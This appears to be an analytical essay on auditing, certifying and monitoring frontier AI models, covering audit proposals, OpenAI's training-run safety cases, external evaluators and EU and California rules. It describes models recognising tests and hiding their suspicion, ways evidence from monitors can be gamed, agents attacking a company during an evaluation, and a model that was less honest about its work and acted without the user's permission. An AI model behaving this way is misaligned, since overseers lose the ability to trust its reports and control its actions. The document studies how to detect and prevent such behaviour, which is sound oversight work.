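Both cases came to light because someone measured the same quantity in conditions that nobody had prepared for. AI inspectors often can't do this because they have no instrument for measuring a hidden aim, whereas a car's exhaust can be measured wherever it goes. Developers can count frequent problems, such as false claims about finished work, during ordinary use. But a model that would sabotage one important project might work honestly for years before doing so.

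Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer may then sincerely report a good result and be wrong, which penalties for fraud won't prevent.

A road test would also be less reliable for a capable AI model than it was for a car. Volkswagen's software checked for a few fixed signals that an ordinary drive didn't produce. A language model can use any detail of its situation as a signal, including details the inspectors didn't know were unusual. Texas students knew NAEP had no consequences for them, but they had no reason to hide what they could do.

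### What a frontier audit would involve

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that cover much more than testing a finished model. Outside experts would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also include models that the company uses only internally.

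Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas at lower levels they can mainly report on one system. The proposal recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. It recommends that leading companies aim soon for AAL-2, which requires more non-public information. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

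The AALs measure confidence in the audit's conclusions and don't grade the model, so a company could receive a damning report at a high level. They concern deception by the company, and even an audit that rules this out could miss deception by the model.

Auditors would get access to model internals, training processes, records of computing power, governance documents and staff, depending on the scope and level of the audit. A few team members could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors who saw only the final model couldn't tell whether it passed the first time or after 20 adjustments, but training records would show the earlier versions and what changed between them.

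Several parts of the proposal are meant to stop audits from becoming a formality. Auditors should be able to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of using the ones the company prefers. Companies should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor, so the terms of engagement should be standard and financial ties public. People who move between auditing and industry should wait before starting the new job. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one does for accounting firms in the United States. Audit conclusions should list the assumptions they rest on and expire when one of these no longer holds.

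Shopping around for an auditor gives a faulty model more chances to pass. If the model has a 20% chance of satisfying each auditor, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, a company that privately asks five has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval.

Brundage and colleagues also want criteria that companies can't game, and procedures that are transparent and reproducible wherever possible. These goals conflict if "transparent" means that the company sees every test case in advance. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the standard, keep the cases secret until the audit is over, and use new cases next time. Secrecy guards against preparation for particular questions, as in Texas, but it does little against a model that detects the type of test, which is closer to what Volkswagen's cars did.

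Governments could do this work instead of private companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one developer's proposals for legislation, notes that those proposals assume a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise. A government assessor has one clear advantage in preventing gaming, because the company neither selects nor pays it.

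### Certifying results in the world

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose basing certification mainly on what happens after release. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal practices, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. They argue that a buyer can't tell from a description of good practices whether those practices worked.

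Critics say that current evaluation usually examines a model in isolation, although its effects depend on who uses it, for what purpose and with what supervision. They add that evaluation takes place before release, so it misses later changes in the model and its users. Capable models can also recognise tests and change their behaviour, which makes evaluation least reliable for the models where it is most needed.

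The paper also explains why the market doesn't solve the problem on its own. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful, they discount both developers' claims, and the careful one gets no return on its extra costs. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to people who might sue it. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

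Certification by results works best when results are frequent and someone can attribute them to the system. For example, a hospital could compare diagnoses made with and without an AI assistant over several months. Certification by results works badly for rare, severe harm, because a certifier would have to wait for the harm to happen. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare trust in AI with trust in a car, which depends on safety standards, tests and records of incidents on the road. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests, but their excess emissions continued for years before anyone outside the company measured them.

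The two proposals are compatible. An auditor could judge from training records and internal tests whether a release is acceptable, and a certifier could later check that judgment against data from real use. If certified models cause as many incidents as others, the certificate has little value, and the inspectors will have learned this from evidence the developer did not prepare.

### Safety cases for training runs

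A dangerous model can cause harm before anyone considers releasing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to justify continuing a training run as well as releasing its result. They would need structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI says it is still building towards that standard.

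Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing AI systems as well as deploying them. A safety case requires the developer to make the argument and supply the evidence, whereas an ordinary test only requires a score above some limit.

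OpenAI's guidelines divide the argument into three parts: training the model to behave well, containing it if it doesn't, and monitoring what it does. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, describes the evidence and the approval process in detail. Before a run, people and AI agents review the training tasks and repair those that would reward cheating. During the run, the developer tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. A monitor checks for known kinds of misconduct, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

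The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set limits on models' ability to recognize tests, and that exceeding those limits should block further progress. Graders should not see the model's chain of thought, and developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

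Once the team has written its safety case, another member writes a dissent, looking for gaps in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the evidence. According to 卜, a senior leader is also directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes safety in performance reviews.

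Nearly all of this is process evidence, and a run can now stop because of it, so the team has a reason to improve it. Some kinds of evidence are easier than others to improve without making the run safer.

| Evidence in the safety case | Change that makes the run safer | Change that only improves the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely writes that it suspects a test | Make the tests more realistic | Teach the model to leave out its suspicion |
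| The monitor raises few priority alerts | Remove the rewards for misconduct | Give fewer kinds of event priority |
| Reviewers find few faulty training tasks | Repair the tasks | Search only for known faults |
| Graders don't see the reasoning | Remove it from their input | None, if the developer checks the input itself |
| Storage prevents changes to agent records | Protect every record | Leave some activity out of the records |

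The limit on test recognition is the most vulnerable to gaming. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a model suspects a test in 40% of test runs but writes this down in only half of them, giving a measured rate of 20%. If the developer makes the tests more realistic and suspicion falls to 20%, the measured rate drops to 10%. The rate also drops to 10% if the model suspects a test as often as before but writes it down only a quarter of the time. In the second case, the developer is allowed to continue only because it has less evidence of the model's suspicion. This can happen unintentionally, because a team that tries several changes and keeps whichever lowers the measured rate may get either result.

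The last two rows are stronger evidence because an auditor can check them directly, by searching the graders' input for reasoning or comparing the stored records with network logs. These checks establish that the developer followed a procedure. That is some reason to trust the other evidence, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

The dissent is the best protection against a misleading count, since its writer has to look for other explanations of a good result. But the writer works for the same company and may be a colleague of the people whose run would stop. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi says the full set of guidelines is a good list to aim for but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he asks OpenAI to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops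 it. Otherwise a team that improved only its containment would record fewer incidents without any change in the model's behaviour.

### Monitorability as a condition for going further

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before each advance. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

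In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more formal role for monitorability. They suggested common limits on AI capability that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on monitorability because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

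If a model had to be monitorable to be released, companies would have a commercial reason to preserve readable reasoning, which they lack if a less monitorable model is cheaper and sells just as well. They would also have a reason to optimize for the monitorability measure, so a useful criterion would need tests that the developer had not used during training. It would also need separate minimum scores for detecting serious misconduct, because an average over many tests can hide a loss in one area, as OpenAI's experiments showed.

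The measure of capability has a similar weakness. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If a limit were based on perplexity alone, a company close to it could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning without reaching it. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

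### Outside researchers inside OpenAI

Auditors need access to process evidence to judge it, but developers worry about giving away secrets. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, OpenAI tried giving two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, controlled access to assess its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each nonprofit sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on its premises and lent them devices that stayed in the building.

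OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary that the public received. The evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had removed, so a reader can't tell whether an omission protects a trade secret or hides an important weakness. METR had published more about omissions in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement makes a report much more useful without revealing any secrets.

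OpenAI signed longer agreements with four organisations in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have done so in tests or internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

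The rules for conversations with staff are tighter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

The other three agreements have narrower purposes. METR had proposed a broader survey, but it will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. Transluce, which studies AI evaluation, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, so its work is closer to diagnosis than to an audit.

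Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have access similar to employees'. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

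Internal messages matter more for certification than for finding technical faults. A researcher needs the code and a way to test it to find a weakness in a monitor, but may need to read what a team wrote at the time to discover that it tried six versions of a test and reported the best. thezvi makes the related objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

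### What laws and the White House accord require

The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Those that sign the code must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody suitable. These evaluators test the model, and the developer reports on the wider process. The European Commission can also carry out its own evaluation and appoint experts for it.

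California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their approach to severe risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to pass an outside audit. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices, including its use of external experts, fit this law and the European code.

Two other California bills approached auditing differently in their 2025 versions. SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. Such a defence makes a certificate more valuable, which increases the pressure on developers to get one from the least demanding organisation. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report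 auditors' misconduct, but it did not list what auditors should inspect in a model.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. In such an assessment, assessors check whether a company has adequate monitoring, containment and review. A company could have all of these and still release a model with a fault that these controls don't detect.

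### Who knows the test, who picks the inspector and who may try again

Volkswagen knew the certification test in detail, ran most of it itself and was allowed to recall and update its cars after they failed on the road. The same three conditions affect how reliable a pass is for an AI model.

| Arrangement | Does the developer know the test? | Who chooses the inspector? | Can the developer retry? |
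|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Yes, its own staff write the argument and run most of the tests | OpenAI | Yes, a run can resume once its safety case holds again |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | It agrees the scope, but METR can choose its own searches | OpenAI, by agreement with each organisation | There is no pass mark |
| Auditing as Brundage and colleagues propose | It knows the standard, but not every criterion | The company, under rules against shopping around | The design principles set no limit |
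| EU Code of Practice | Mostly, since it runs many of the evaluations | The developer, although the Commission can appoint its own experts | Yes, after adding safeguards and assessing the risks again |
| White House accord, as OpenAI applies it | It agrees the scope in advance | OpenAI | There is no pass mark |

Developers need to know some of the tests so they can find faults, and this does little harm if someone else keeps a separate set for the final decision. Letting developers choose their inspector creates a problem that is harder to correct. Even an honest inspector may hesitate to publish harsh criticism if it wants to be invited back, and it may never get the access it would need to find serious faults. Standard contracts and public reasons for ending an agreement would help. Choosing the inspector at random from an approved list would also help, because developers would gain nothing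 by looking for a lenient one.

It would make no sense to forbid retries, since the purpose of finding a fault is to fix it. But repeated patching can leave most of the passing models misaligned, as the earlier extension of MacDermott's example showed, so the inspector has to know about the failures. A certificate could list them and require new cases after each one. Neither condition would be expensive compared with training, and auditors with access to training records could verify both.

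OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to thezvi's account, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. OpenAI hoped to return to the same base model and run new reinforcement learning, which is safer than patching the failed model. But the developers still know which tests it failed, and the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A better result on the same tests would therefore need support from tests that neither the developers nor the model could anticipate.
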